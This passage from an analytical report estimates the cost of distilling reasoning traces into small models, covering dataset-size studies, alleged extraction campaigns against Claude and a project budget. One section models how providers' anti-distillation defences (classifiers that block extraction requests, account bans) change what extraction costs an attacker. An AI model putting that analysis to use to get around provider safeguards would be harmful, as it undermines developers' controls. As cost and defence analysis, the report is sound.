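All these ratios are for a single training run. Five runs on V4-Pro's traces would cost almost three times as much as the traces. With Fable 5.2 at the standard price, the traces would still cost 37 times as much as five runs.

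Tasks that use tools can raise the ratio even with an open-weight teacher. If GLM-5's $9.90 per task bought one successful record of 30,000 tokens, training the larger student on it for three epochs would cost about four cents, and the ratio would be roughly 240. Most of the $9.90 would pay for failed attempts and repeated reading, which do not appear in the training data.

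## Experiments on how many traces are needed and how good they must be

A 32-billion-parameter student can improve greatly at competition mathematics when trained on 1,000 or fewer traces. In the largest public study, a seven-billion-parameter student was still improving at 1.2 million traces, but its last points of accuracy cost over 100 times as much as its first.

### The OpenThoughts experiments

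That study comes from OpenThoughts, a project that publishes training data for reasoning models. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe more than 1,000 experiments in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. In each one, they made a dataset of 31,600 traces, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and gave the student eight tests in mathematics, programming and science. They worked through one choice at a time, from the source of the questions to the teacher, and kept the best option before moving on.

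They then used the winning recipe to make 1.2 million traces and trained the same student on them. The student's average over 12 tests rose from 24.0% to 55.3%. DeepSeek's distilled model of about the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 42.9%.

Generating the 1.2 million traces took 22,000 H100-hours, and one training run took 25,000 A100-hours. At $3 an hour, the traces cost $66,000 and the run $75,000, for a total of just under 12 cents per trace. Both would probably be cheaper now. A sample of the traces averaged 11,600 tokens, and generating a trace of that length with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs 2.3 cents, compared with 5.5 cents for each of the original traces. If the A100s had reached 36% of their top speed, as the GPUs in *Compress-Distill* did, the training run would have taken about 8,000 A100-hours.

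In the search for the recipe, each set of 31,600 traces cost about $300 through DeepSeek's API, or one cent per trace. If training took as long per trace as in the final run, each experiment would have cost about $2,400 including tests. At that rate, 1,000 experiments would have cost $2.4 million, 17 times the cost of the final traces and training run, though the team had time on public supercomputers.

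### What each extra point of accuracy costs

The table gives the student's scores at three dataset sizes. The 12,000 traces are a random sample from the final dataset. The costs cover the traces, at the same price per trace for every size, and one training run. Each "cost per added point" is relative to the row above.

| Traces | Cost | AIME 2024 | Cost per added point | GPQA Diamond | Cost per added point |
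|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | | 24.6% | |
| 12,000 | $1,410 | 34.0% | $74 | 45.6% | $67 |
| 100,000 | $11,750 | 54.3% | $510 | 51.0% | $1,910 |
| 1.2 million | $141,000 | 69.0% | $8,800 | 53.7% | $47,900 |

A cheaper teacher or faster GPUs would lower these prices, but the last points gained on AIME would still cost far more than the first. The final price for GPQA Diamond is very uncertain, because a difference of 2.7 points on 198 questions could easily be due to chance.

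Scores on other tests followed different patterns. On MATH500, the student scored 84.0%, 89.0% and 90.0% at the three sizes, so the last 1.1 million traces added only one point. On one set of programming problems it scored 40.7%, 43.7% and 64.5%, with most of the improvement coming at the largest size. Guha and colleagues saw several such dips and jumps, which retraining and retesting the models didn't fully explain.

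The recipe mattered as well as the number of traces. The project's first dataset had 114,000 traces, and a student of the same size trained on it scored 29.3% on AIME 2024. A student trained on the 12,000 traces made with the final recipe scored at least as high for about a tenth of the money.

### Improving the traces without paying more for them

Much of that improvement came from choosing better questions, which adds little to the cost. Among 27 sources of programming questions, students trained on the best source averaged 17.2 points higher than those trained on the worst. Mixing the two best sources gave scores about five points higher than mixing 16. Choosing questions that a cheap OpenAI model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added another four to six points over choosing at random.

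The experiments also tested whether every trace needs a new question. With the same total number of traces, students trained in science on 16 answers to each question averaged 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for those trained on one answer to each. At 16 answers per question, a dataset of 31,600 traces would need only 1,975 questions. If an expert paid $50 an hour took an hour to write each question, the questions would cost about $99,000 instead of $1.58 million.

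This saving has a limit. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained students to complete tasks with a command line. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between 31,600 and 100,000 traces. The smallest of their four sources had only 997 distinct tasks, so they had a model rewrite those into more than 21,000 variants. With the variants included, the same increase in traces raised the student's score by 7.7 points on a set of software repairs and by 5.0 points on a set of command-line tasks.

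Filtering the answers was a poor use of money for small students. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, then compared several ways of choosing half of them. In mathematics, students averaged 41.6% when trained on a random half and 40.0% when trained on answers that a GPT model had checked. No filter in any subject clearly beat training on all the answers. Skipping this step saves the cost of checking and lets the trainer use every trace.

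The result may not apply to larger students. Removing unverified answers from the project's first dataset lowered a seven-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%.

Wrong answers may do little harm because the student mostly learns how to work through a problem, as Li and colleagues' results with damaged traces also suggest. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared a student trained only on traces with correct answers with one trained only on traces with wrong answers. The student trained on wrong answers scored slightly higher on AIME 2024, 40.0% against 37.3%, perhaps because the problems the teacher got wrong were harder.

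Keeping only short traces to save money did much more damage. When Guha and colleagues removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens from the sample of 12,000, the average trace length fell by more than half, but the AIME 2024 score fell from 34.0% to 22.0%. Students in *Compress-Distill* lost much less from shortened traces, though most of their questions were easier.

### Whether a better teacher is worth the price

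The strongest model was often not the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by about nine points on GPQA Diamond and by 22 on a set of engineering entrance exams. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's traces scored higher on average, by 1.9 points with programming questions and 2.6 with mathematics. QwQ-32B is also small enough to run on a single GPU.

In two studies, a commercial model was a worse teacher than an open-weight one. Guha and colleagues compared traces from Claude 3.7 and R1 for the 1,000 questions in s1. The student trained on Claude's traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 51.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 56.7% and 63.6% with R1's. In Raoof and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of five models at the tasks but the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. One possible reason is that OpenAI doesn't show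 customers the full reasoning.

Replacing the teacher with a newer, cheaper model can make little difference to the student's score. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a student scored 80.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and 81.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a single run of each.

A teacher can still be too weak, which is clearest with larger datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues compared teachers with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the smaller teacher, the student's best average score was 21.6%, and four times as much training lowered it to 20.8%. With the larger teacher, the same increase raised the score from 26.1% to 35.5%. A trainer who tests a small teacher on a few hundred traces could therefore conclude too early that it is good enough.

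Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much a small student model learns from commercial models when it sees different amounts of their work. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on about 5,000 school word problems from GSM8K or 5,000 harder problems from MATH. The last row gives the results for a free open-weight teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
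|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Traces from the open-weight teacher | about 57% | 15.2% |

Training on summaries helped the student less than training on full traces but still produced a real improvement, and training on answers alone generally helped less than summaries. Including the working made a very large difference on GSM8K and added one to five points on MATH over training on final answers alone. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from learning to finish and present an answer, since the problems are easy and the untrained student solved fewer than 1% of them. The free teacher did about as well as the commercial ones on both tests, so paying for commercial traces would not have helped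 this student.

The form of the reasoning also affects how well the student performs. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) rewrote traces in a way that human readers generally found just as informative. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the originals.

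Changing the wording of the traces can also help. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compared Claude Fable 5's own reasoning with substitute traces written by an open model, using the same 5,000 coding questions and Fable's answers in both sets. A nine-billion-parameter student trained on the substitutes scored 68.3% on one coding test and 59.5% on another, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on Fable's reasoning. Scores on three general tests were about the same.

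These results come from one training run per dataset, and the student trained on Fable's own reasoning fell to 33.5% on the first test partway through training before recovering. Wang also has an interest in the outcome because the substitute traces are available through an API. Still, the experiment suggests that a student can learn at least as well from substitutes as from the real reasoning, which would make access to hidden reasoning less valuable.

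The teacher's answers still mattered. Another student, trained on a Qwen model's reasoning and answers, scored only 47.0% and 24.6% on the two coding tests. It therefore makes sense to test an expensive teacher for coding before ruling it out.

### The argument for 1,000 traces

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for small datasets. It reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 817 examples, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. An earlier approach that used about 100 times as many examples scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

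"LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" argues that a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. The number of traces needed would then depend on how complete the student's knowledge is, not on how hard the problems are. The s1 results fit this explanation.

At one cent each, 817 traces would cost about $8, but as with s1, most of the cost of a small dataset can come from selecting the questions. Ye and colleagues started with a pool of tens of millions. They removed those that a Qwen model could solve in a few attempts, then had stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, try the rest several times. If the Qwen model wrote 1,000 tokens per attempt at $0.40 per million tokens, one attempt at each of ten million questions would cost $4,000.

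Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating traces is another way to use fewer of them. Olmo 3 7B trained for 128 passes over 400 traces beat the same model trained once on 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. Both runs had the same number of training steps, and each fitted within a day on one H100, which would cost at most $72. At one cent per trace, the larger dataset would cost $512 and the smaller one $4.

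Much of the benefit came from the model learning to finish its answers before reaching the length limit. It finished only 24% of them after one pass through the large dataset, but about 89% after 32 passes through a smaller one. The researchers didn't find a full explanation for the gains, which levelled off once the model could predict nearly every token in the training data.

### Why a million traces can still help

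Guha and colleagues also trained their seven-billion-parameter student on LIMO and on s1.1, a version of the s1 dataset with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They report that their own data did better at every scale they compared, and that performance on many tests kept rising up to about a million traces.

This doesn't contradict the claim about small datasets, because LIMO and s1 used much larger students. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on Bespoke Labs' 17,000 traces scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, while a seven-billion-parameter student trained on the same traces scored 14.3%, no better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the training. The larger model had probably already learned most of the mathematics it needed, so the traces could help it use that knowledge. The smaller one seems to have needed many more examples before its reasoning improved.

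The student's starting point matters even between models of similar size. After training on the same 100,000 OpenThoughts traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.3% on AIME 2024 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 37.0%. Llama gained almost as many points as Qwen but started at about 5%.

A larger student may therefore be better value than more traces. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on the first OpenThoughts dataset, which has 114,000 traces, averaged 64.5% on the project's eight main tests. The seven-billion-parameter student trained on 1.2 million better traces averaged 63.3%. At the rates used above, with training costs scaled up for the larger model, the larger student would cost about $39,000 to produce and the smaller one about $141,000. However, the larger student would cost more to run.

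The two sides also look at different parts of the curve. A thousand traces can produce the largest single improvement, and the next million can still add to it. How soon the curve flattens also depends on the test. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.8% to 79.7% as the dataset grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, but the last two increases in size added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. A trainer who needs a modest improvement could stop well before that, though one who needs a small student to solve the hardest problems might have to pay for the additional traces.

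### Facts the student doesn't know

An older study suggests that these results may not carry over to specialised fields. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned students of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily, automatic tests showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT's level. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Imitation of style may also explain why Alpaca nearly tied with an OpenAI model in a blind comparison that year.

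Later work changed part of this conclusion. Students trained on reasoning traces do much better on tests with definite right answers, so they have learned more than a style that impresses raters. The newer traces include the steps that lead to an answer, which ChatGPT's short responses in 2023 mostly didn't. Students also now start with more knowledge for the traces to bring out.

The problem of missing knowledge remains. Every trace can demonstrate the same habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, so a student sees them thousands of times in a small dataset. It sees a particular fact only in the traces that happen to use it. Suppose a student lacks *F* facts, needs to see each one in *m* different traces, and finds *k* of them in an average trace. If the traces cover the facts evenly, the number needed is

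**N = F × m ÷ k**

With invented values of 10,000 facts, 20 traces per fact and five facts per trace, *N* is 40,000. Rare facts would raise *N*, because a trainer would have to buy many traces that repeat common facts to get enough that contain the rare ones. The teacher would also have to know the facts, and filtering would probably matter more, since a wrong trace could teach the student something false.

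The OpenThoughts results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. On GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the seven-billion-parameter student scored 53.7% with 1.2 million traces, still below the 57.6% that the 32-billion-parameter s1 model scored with 1,000. On AIME 2024, where knowledge matters less, the extra traces made up for the student's smaller size, and it scored 69.0% to s1's 50.0%.

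The student's score on a set of expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teacher scored only 10.3% on the same questions and so could hardly have taught the student the answers.

Specialised work is much easier to teach when the question includes the necessary information. Guha and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter student to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. DeepSeek-R1 answered 2,000 examples five times each, and the researchers kept the traces that matched the majority answer. The student's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%, above the teacher's 73.9%. Choosing the traces with expert labels instead raised it only to 82.8%. At one cent per trace, the 10,000 traces would cost $100, although long legal opinions would raise the input cost.

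## What reported extraction campaigns would have cost

AI companies accuse their rivals of running the largest distillation projects on record without permission. Anthropic has disclosed how many exchanges it attributes to several of these campaigns, but not what they cost. At list prices, the smallest would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and the largest tens of millions.

### From exchanges to dollars

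In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In late June it accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign of this kind, as Uren reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, puts that campaign at over 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

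Anthropic's later counts are much higher. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July. That period overlaps with the earlier one, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

An exchange is normally one request and the model's response. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, assumed in Interconnects that each response contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. As a rough check, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has about 20 billion tokens in 2.3 million examples, or about 8,700 tokens each, which is a little below Lambert's range.

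These estimates use Opus 5's price of $25 per million output tokens. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page on a personal wiki, lists the same price for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two of the models in the later campaigns. At 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens and cost $37,500. At 25,000 tokens each, they would cost about $94,000.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges, at least | Output tokens | Cost at list price |
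|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $37,500 to $94,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $850,000 to $2.1 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $3.3 to $8.1 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion | $100,000 to $250,000 |
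| Alibaba, first count | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | $7.2 to $18 million |
| Alibaba, later count | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | $38 to $94 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion | $5.8 to $14.4 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $850,000 to $2.1 million |
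| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion | $3.0 to $7.6 million |

All these counts are allegations by Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the numbers it collected. SCSP also mentions that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about its supply of GPUs.

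In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Anthropic's counts cover only Claude, so a company that used several teacher models may have spent more than the table shows.

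### How far the estimates could be off

The dollar figures are more likely too high than too low, mainly because many exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed. Taken literally, the agencies' phrase suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, although the wording may be loose. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost $3.8 million.

Alibaba's total also looks implausibly large as training text. Using Lambert's lengths, it is 75 to 190 times the size of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, while Lambert considers ten times that size reasonable. The data may have been split among several models, since Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Much of it may also have been unusable.

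Not every exchange produces a new trace. Anthropic attributes over three million exchanges in one ten-day period to Zhipu and says most of them cleaned up text Zhipu already had. DeepSeek's first campaign included having Claude grade answers, and grading one may take only a few hundred tokens.

Tool use complicates the estimate further, because one exchange may be a single step of a longer task. In the earlier 30-step tool-use example, an average step has 15,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that step costs 9 cents, or about 2.3 cents with prompt caching. MiniMax's campaign targeted coding and tool use, so its exchanges may have been closer to these steps than to long written answers.

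The agencies say the companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A subscription has a flat price, so the cost per token falls as use rises. The table includes a hypothetical case in which each dollar spent on subscriptions buys usage that would cost five dollars at list prices.

| Assumption about MiniMax's 13 million exchanges | Cost per exchange | Total |
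|---|---|---|
| Lambert's range, output only | 25¢ to 63¢ | $3.3 to $8.1 million |
| The same, at the half-price batch rate | 13¢ to 31¢ | $1.6 to $4.1 million |
| The same at full price, with 50,000 input tokens added | 50¢ to 88¢ | $6.5 to $11.4 million |
| Lambert's range, through subscriptions | 5¢ to 13¢ | $650,000 to $1.6 million |
| 1,000 output tokens | 2.5¢ | $325,000 |
| One step of a tool task, without caching | 9¢ | $1.2 million |
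| One step of a tool task, with caching | 2.3¢ | $290,000 |

The highest total is about 40 times the lowest. The campaign could fall anywhere from Zhang's third tier, which starts at $50,000, to the fifth, which starts at $10 million, although most of the assumptions put it in the third or fourth. The number of exchanges alone is therefore weak evidence of a campaign's budget.

Even these totals measure the value of the service rather than what the companies spent. Anthropic alleges that some of the payments were fraudulent. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to answer their own customers' requests, and those customers' fees may have covered part of the cost.

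Either way, the sums are small for a company of this size. Lambert's range for MiniMax equals 2% to 6% of the $141 million it spent on research computing, according to Denain and Wu, though the two figures may cover different periods.

### What the money buys

Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. The NSA, CISA and FBI likewise say that the accused companies have much shorter development times and spend less, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make faster and larger gains through distillation than they would alone.

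None of these statements includes a figure for the fraction. The agencies do call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading, because it excludes the cost of distilled data. If the allegation is true, the figure does leave out a cost, but that cost may not be large. At $25 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have had to buy 224 billion tokens to double the $5.6 million, or between 9 and 22 million exchanges at Lambert's lengths. Some of the teachers the agencies list, including GPT-5, came out after the original V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

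Lambert thinks the benefit is smaller than these accounts suggest. He wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, although Moonshot's and MiniMax's far more numerous exchanges could meaningfully improve theirs. He also noted that another model's answers can unexpectedly make a student worse.

His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes the rest of the work. A fine-tuning set typically has around a million prompts, and getting them is often the hardest part. After the first round of SFT, a developer still has to generate and filter more data, then improve the model through extensive reinforcement learning. A teacher's saved traces can't replace the reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts.

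The cost of a million prompts supports Lambert's point. At the trace lengths he gives, buying one Opus 5 trace per prompt would cost between $250,000 and $625,000. If each prompt needed just one minute of human attention at $50 an hour, the labour would cost $833,000. Prompts with a working software environment, which Lambert considers especially hard to get, would probably take much longer than a minute.

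But Lambert is mainly discussing what it takes to match leading open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Improving a small student at one kind of problem is a less ambitious goal, and the s1 and OpenThoughts students made large gains from SFT alone. Lambert himself expects distillation to help most when a model moves into a new domain, such as research-level physics problems, where a developer can collect some prompts and have a frontier model answer them.

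Anthropic also says that better reasoning carries over to subjects the exchanges barely mention, and that its own research found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, a project targeting one field might need fewer traces from that field, though it would still have to supply any facts the student model lacks.

The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

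SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't show how much of Chinese models' progress came from distillation and how much from engineering. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. An article in Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. SCSP agrees that distillation may have contributed, but it also recognises real engineering progress.

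### Whether extraction was the cheapest source

On price alone, Claude was a poor choice of teacher. The Qwen teacher in *Compress-Distill* cost about $1.49 per million kept tokens on rented GPUs. At that price, the 130 to 325 billion tokens in the MiniMax estimate would have cost between $194,000 and $484,000, about 6% of Opus 5's list price for the same number of tokens. A company would need a reason to pay the difference, such as better performance on tasks that use tools.

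Another reason, Lambert suggests, is that Chinese companies have trouble getting enough GPUs. Buying a model's output lets them use someone else's computing power and pay as they go instead of committing to a large cluster. A company in that position might pay far more per token than it would cost to run an open-weight teacher.

Other developers can benefit from an extraction campaign without paying for it. CNAS points out that once one company has built the gains into its own model, others can distil from that model. Qwen 3.5, the teacher in *Compress-Distill*, would be an example if Anthropic's allegations about it are true. Alibaba would already have paid for whatever Qwen learned from Claude, so anyone training on Qwen's traces would pay only the marginal cost of running it.

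### How defences change the cost of a usable trace

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

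That figure is for the total number of tokens, so its effect on price depends on how the distillers responded. If they spent as much as before, each token cost 10 to 100 times as much. A million traces of 10,000 tokens would then cost between $2.5 million and $25 million instead of $250,000. If the distillers also cut their spending by 90%, the cost per token stayed the same or rose as much as tenfold. A distiller who gave up entirely would lower the total number of tokens without changing anyone's price.

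Blocked requests can also cost money. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company charges for some requests that its safeguards stop before the model has written anything. These include requests that its classifiers identify as attempts to extract reasoning or to help develop competing models. The customer pays for the input tokens and receives no output. If *s* is the price of a successful request, *f* the price of a failed one and *y* the fraction that succeed, the average cost of each usable trace is

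**s + f × (1 − y) ÷ y**

The table applies this formula to traces of 10,000 tokens, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The short prompt has 412 tokens, as in an example from Anthropic, and the long one has 50,000.

| Requests that succeed | Short prompt, failures blocked at once | Short prompt, failures return useless text of full length | Long prompt, failures blocked at once |
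|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25¢ | 25¢ | 50¢ |
| 1 in 10 | 27¢ | $2.50 | $2.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 46¢ | $25 | $25.25 |

With a short prompt, even 99 blocked requests add only about 20 cents to the price of a trace. The charge for blocked requests seriously deters distillers only when the prompts are long. Defences that return a complete but less useful answer raise the cost much more, because the distiller pays for all the output and may not learn until after training that it had little value.

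These calculations leave out the cost of losing access. Anthropic also bans accounts, which can stop a project even if it has money left. The defences may therefore limit how many traces a distiller can collect more than they raise the price of each one.

According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the success rate in OpenAI's internal extraction tests similarly fell, from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If failed requests cost as much as successful ones, that drop would multiply the cost of each success by 270. O’Shei also reports that OpenAI's student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries. In Wang's experiment, a student learned at least as well from substitute reasoning as from the teacher's own, but the two used different tasks and substitutes, so both results may be correct.

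### What small projects would pay

Most distillation is much smaller than these campaigns and doesn't involve breaking into anything. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation an industry standard and thinks most startups and research groups have probably used Claude, GPT or Gemini models for it in some way. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered, "Partly." The providers' terms generally forbid using their models to build competing ones, though Lambert notes that the providers have rarely enforced this.

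Small projects can be thousands of times cheaper than the reported campaigns. Bespoke Labs' 17,000 traces cost $800. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 760 times as many, and at the lengths Lambert uses, they would have cost 4,000 to 10,000 times as much.

At those lengths, a hobbyist with $500 could buy 800 to 2,000 responses from Opus 5, with only a summary of the reasoning, or 10,000 to 25,000 complete traces from DeepSeek V4-Pro at off-peak prices. Either would be enough for a dataset about the size of LIMO's, which had 817 examples, but only V4-Pro would leave enough money to replace a bad batch several times.

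## A full budget at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 traces

With an open-weight teacher, specialising a 32-billion-parameter student in one technical field would cost about $11,000 for 1,000 kept traces, $14,000 for 10,000, $55,000 for 100,000 and $400,000 for a million. Most of each total is labour. Without it, the costs would be about $250, $1,200, $10,500 and $104,000.

These estimates are for a hypothetical project that trains a small model to answer structural engineering exam questions. Many of these questions have numerical or multiple-choice answers, so a script can mark them. The questions also require knowledge of materials and design rules that a general model may lack.

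### The inputs

In the table, "measured" means a project reported the value, "listed" means it comes from a price list, and "assumed" means it is a guess.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per trace | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Measured range |
| Yield | 80% | two thirds | half | Measured, rounded |
| Open-weight teacher, per million output tokens | $0.60 | $1.98 | $3.96 | Listed |
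| Closed teacher, per million output tokens | $5 | $10 | $40 | Listed |
| Kept traces per question | 16 | 16 | 16 | Measured |
| Sorting, per question used | 0.9¢ | 8¢ | 20¢ | Estimated from s1, partly assumed |
| Filtering, per trace paid for | free | 0.1¢ | 2¢ | Listed |
| GPU-hours per run, per 1,000 traces | 2.25 | 4.5 | 35 | Calculated from measured speeds |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3 | $3 | Assumed |
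| Training runs | 2 | 5 | 14 | Low and high measured, central assumed |
| Testing one model | $3 | $25 | $50 | Listed prices, assumed test size |
| Technical staff, hours for up to 10,000 traces | 40 | 160 | 480 | Assumed |
| Expert time per question | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Expert time on the test | none | 50 hours | 900 hours | Assumed |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $50 | $100 | Assumed |

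The budget's trace lengths may be too high for routine exam questions. In *Compress-Distill*, the Qwen teacher averaged about 3,500 tokens on one large set of medical exam questions. The high-cost estimate assumes that half the traces are usable, based on *s1*, where an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 selected traces correct. *s1* kept the incorrect traces, but a project that wanted 1,000 correct ones would have had to buy almost twice as many.

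The low and central values for training use the formula from the price section, with three passes through the data. The s1 run took seven GPU-hours for 1,000 traces of about 4,000 tokens, nearly four times as much GPU time per token as the central value, so the high value uses the s1 rate. For the number of runs, the low value uses the Olmo 3 ratio for a settled recipe, and the high value uses the ratio for the whole search.

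Filtering costs nothing if a script checks the answers. In the central case, GPT-6 Luna also reads each trace, at OpenAI's list price of $0.10 per million input tokens. In the high case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads them at Anthropic's batch rate of $1 per million.

The test has 200 questions, and each model answers every question eight times. The project tests the original student and the model from each training run. In the central case, the questions come from past exam papers, and an expert spends 15 minutes checking each one. In the high case, experts have to write the whole test.

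Technical staff build the data pipeline, run the training and diagnose failures. Their hours double at 100,000 traces and again at a million, because larger datasets take more work to clean and monitor.

### With an open-weight teacher

For 10,000 kept traces, the central calculation is:

- **Prompts:** 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 questions, at 8¢ each = $50
- **Traces:** 10,000 ÷ ⅔ = 15,000 requests, at 10,000 tokens × $1.98 per million = $297
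- **Filtering:** 15,000 traces × 0.1¢ = $15
- **Training:** 5 runs × 45 GPU-hours × $3 = $675
- **Evaluation:** 6 models × $25 = $150
- **Labour:** 160 hours of technical staff, 50 hours on the test and 52 hours checking questions, at $50 = $13,100

The next table repeats this at each size. Each cell gives the central value, with the low and high values in brackets.

| Cost line | 1,000 traces | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
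|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (P) | $5 ($1–$13) | $50 ($6–$125) | $500 ($56–$1,250) | $5,000 ($560–$12,500) |
| Traces (T) | $30 ($4–$158) | $297 ($38–$1,580) | $2,970 ($375–$15,800) | $29,700 ($3,750–$158,000) |
| Filtering (V) | $2 ($0–$40) | $15 ($0–$400) | $150 ($0–$4,000) | $1,500 ($0–$40,000) |
| Training runs (n × C) | $68 ($7–$1,470) | $675 ($68–$14,700) | $6,750 ($675–$147,000) | $67,500 ($6,750–$1.47 million) |
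| Evaluation (E) | $150 ($10–$750) | $150 ($10–$750) | $150 ($10–$750) | $150 ($10–$750) |
| Labour (L): technical staff | $8,000 ($2,000–$48,000) | $8,000 ($2,000–$48,000) | $16,000 ($4,000–$96,000) | $32,000 ($8,000–$192,000) |
| Labour (L): experts on the test | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) | $2,500 ($0–$90,000) |
| Labour (L): experts on questions | $260 ($52–$1,560) | $2,600 ($520–$15,600) | $26,000 ($5,200–$156,000) | $260,000 ($52,000–$1.56 million) |
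| **Total without labour** | **$250 ($21–$2,430)** | **$1,190 ($120–$17,600)** | **$10,500 ($1,120–$169,000)** | **$104,000 ($11,100–$1.68 million)** |
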